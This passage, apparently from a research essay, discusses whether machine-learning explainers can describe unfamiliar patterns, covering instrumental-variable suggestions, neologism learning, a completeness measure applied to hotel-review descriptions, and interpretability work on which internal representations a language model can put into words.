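Explainers are trained on what people have already written, so they may describe an unfamiliar pattern in terms of the nearest familiar idea. In *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models*, a review of economic research, Liang (2025) warns that their explanations may stay within existing knowledge, at least for now. For example, besides the link between surprise and clicks, HypotheSAEs found that speeches mentioning illegal immigration are more likely to come from Republicans. Liang calls its hypotheses "more intuitive than surprising", but values the method for making the search for hypotheses more systematic.

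One economist made this judgement from published examples, without measuring what people expected. A list of intuitive findings also doesn't prove that the explainer is biased. Editors and politicians already know a good deal about what works, so the strongest patterns in headlines and speeches may be familiar ones.

Patterns that researchers know to be odd provide a better test. Explainers can report a direction that contradicts common knowledge, as GPT-4 did for the altered *Titanic* curve and GPT-6 Astra did for the stroke models. But sex and age are familiar variables, so these tests did not require a new concept. The number lists did require the explainer to look beyond the obvious explanation, and GPT-5.4-mini described a puzzle solver.

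Liang also reports work by Sukjin Han on using language models to find *instrumental variables*. To measure how schooling affects earnings, economists look for something that changes how long people stay in school but affects earnings in no other way. The models suggested known answers, such as the distance to the nearest college, and new ones, such as campus crime rates and campus housing capacity. Experts rated the new ones as only slightly less valid. The models went beyond the standard answers, but they did so by applying familiar ideas to a new purpose.

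A finding can also be new when it is described in familiar terms, as Peng and colleagues point out. In the pneumonia project, every doctor knew what asthma was, but its link with survival was surprising. Grooming is a familiar idea too, yet in the study of mug shots, strangers named it and court staff did not.

This reply is convincing when people did not expect the link, which researchers can check by asking them to guess its direction before they see the result. Many people would probably have guessed which party talks more about illegal immigration. The reply also doesn't apply to patterns that no familiar concept describes. If an explainer proposes only familiar ideas, its results will look the same whether unfamiliar patterns are absent or it has missed them.

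### New words, examples and the share left over

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim proposed in 2025 that people and machines need new words for concepts that existing words don't capture. In *neologism learning*, a related method that Hu and colleagues describe, researchers add a new word to a model's vocabulary and train the numbers that represent it on varied examples of a concept. The training gives the model a way to refer to the concept, and the model can then explain the word in ordinary language. A person who sees the new word still needs that explanation or examples, and the explanation will be incomplete if ordinary language can't express the concept.

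Examples can sometimes teach readers a pattern that a description does not. Ludwig and Mullainathan's participants learned to tell the morphed faces apart before they had to name a difference. A researcher could therefore show readers labelled examples, with or without a description, and test them on new cases. But no number of examples will teach readers to see a difference that their eyes can't detect.

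When neither words nor examples capture the whole pattern, researchers can at least report how much is missing. Liang describes a measure called *completeness*, which Fudenberg and colleagues developed for economic models:

Completeness = (E_baseline − E_model) / (E_baseline − E_best)

The completeness of an economic model is (E_baseline − E_model) / (E_baseline − E_best), where E_baseline is the error of a naive prediction, E_model is the error of the economic model, and E_best is the lowest error anyone could achieve with the same information. To adapt this measure to a description of a machine-learning model, one can replace E_baseline with a reader's error without the description, E_model with the reader's error with it, and E_best with the error of the machine-learning model. Subtracting the result from 1 gives the share of the model's improvement over the unaided reader that the description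 doesn't capture.

For the hotel reviews, the measured benefit of the descriptions depends heavily on the baseline. Claude Haiku 4.5 classified 66.9% of the reviews correctly without help and 69.6% with the descriptions, while the classifier of Lai and colleagues reached 86.3% on reviews from the same collection. The descriptions therefore closed about 14% of the gap between Claude's unaided accuracy and the classifier's. If the baseline were guessing, at 50%, the figure would be 54%, but most of that would be due to what Claude already knew.

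A description can score high on completeness even if people can't understand it. In the experiment with number lists, the average prediction error was 0.516 with the model's default prompt and 0.410 with the teacher's real prompt. SALVE's prompts lowered the error to 0.437, a completeness of about 75%. Another method's prompts were strings of unrelated tokens that never named the animal, yet they lowered the error to 0.452, a completeness of about 60%. A completeness score is therefore most informative alongside a test of whether readers can apply the description.

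### What a language model can put into words

An explainer may also detect something that it can't report. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, studied which parts of a model's internal activity it can put into words, mainly in Claude Sonnet 4.5. Their *Jacobian lens* finds a direction in that activity for each token in the model's vocabulary. Moving the activity in this direction makes the model more likely to produce the token, now or later. For each layer ℓ, the researchers calculate

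J_ℓ = E[ ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t ]

Here h_ℓ,t is the activity at layer ℓ and position t in the text, and h_final,t′ is the activity at the final layer at the same or a later position. The derivative measures how a small change in the first affects the second. Averaging over 1,000 prompts picks out what the model is generally ready to output, rather than what it outputs in one context.

Typically, no more than 25 of these directions are strongly active at once. Together they account for at most 10% of the variation in the model's activity. When the researchers extracted the model's representation of a single concept, such as a sport or a country, only 6% to 7% of it lay along these directions.

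That small part largely determines what the model reports. In one test, the model was asked to think of an item in a category, such as a sport, and then name it. The researchers replaced its choice with another item by changing only the part of the representation along the lens directions. The new item appeared among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials. Changing the much larger remainder by the same amount had this effect in only 5%.

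The model also uses information without putting it into reportable form. Gurnee and colleagues gave it a Spanish passage and swapped the lens direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French". The model then answered "French" when asked to name the language, and named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author in that language. But it still wrote fluent Spanish when asked to continue the passage. In another test, the model continued a text and broke the lines at about the right width, although no numbers appeared in the lens. Numbers did appear when the model was asked how long the lines were, so it could put the information into reportable form when the task required it.

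The 90% figure is a share of variation, not a count of concepts, so it doesn't show that 90% of what a model knows is beyond words. The lens can also miss concepts that take more than one token to name. More importantly, someone else may easily describe something that a model isn't ready to say. For example, "The model keeps track of the length of the line" plainly describes a process that didn't appear in the lens.

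The results also don't show how often this limits explainers. An explainer might use a pattern in its examples to sort new cases correctly but be unable to name it. Researchers could test for this by having the explainer classify new examples and comparing its accuracy with a second copy's, where the second copy has only the description. If the explainer did much better, it would probably have picked up something its description left out.
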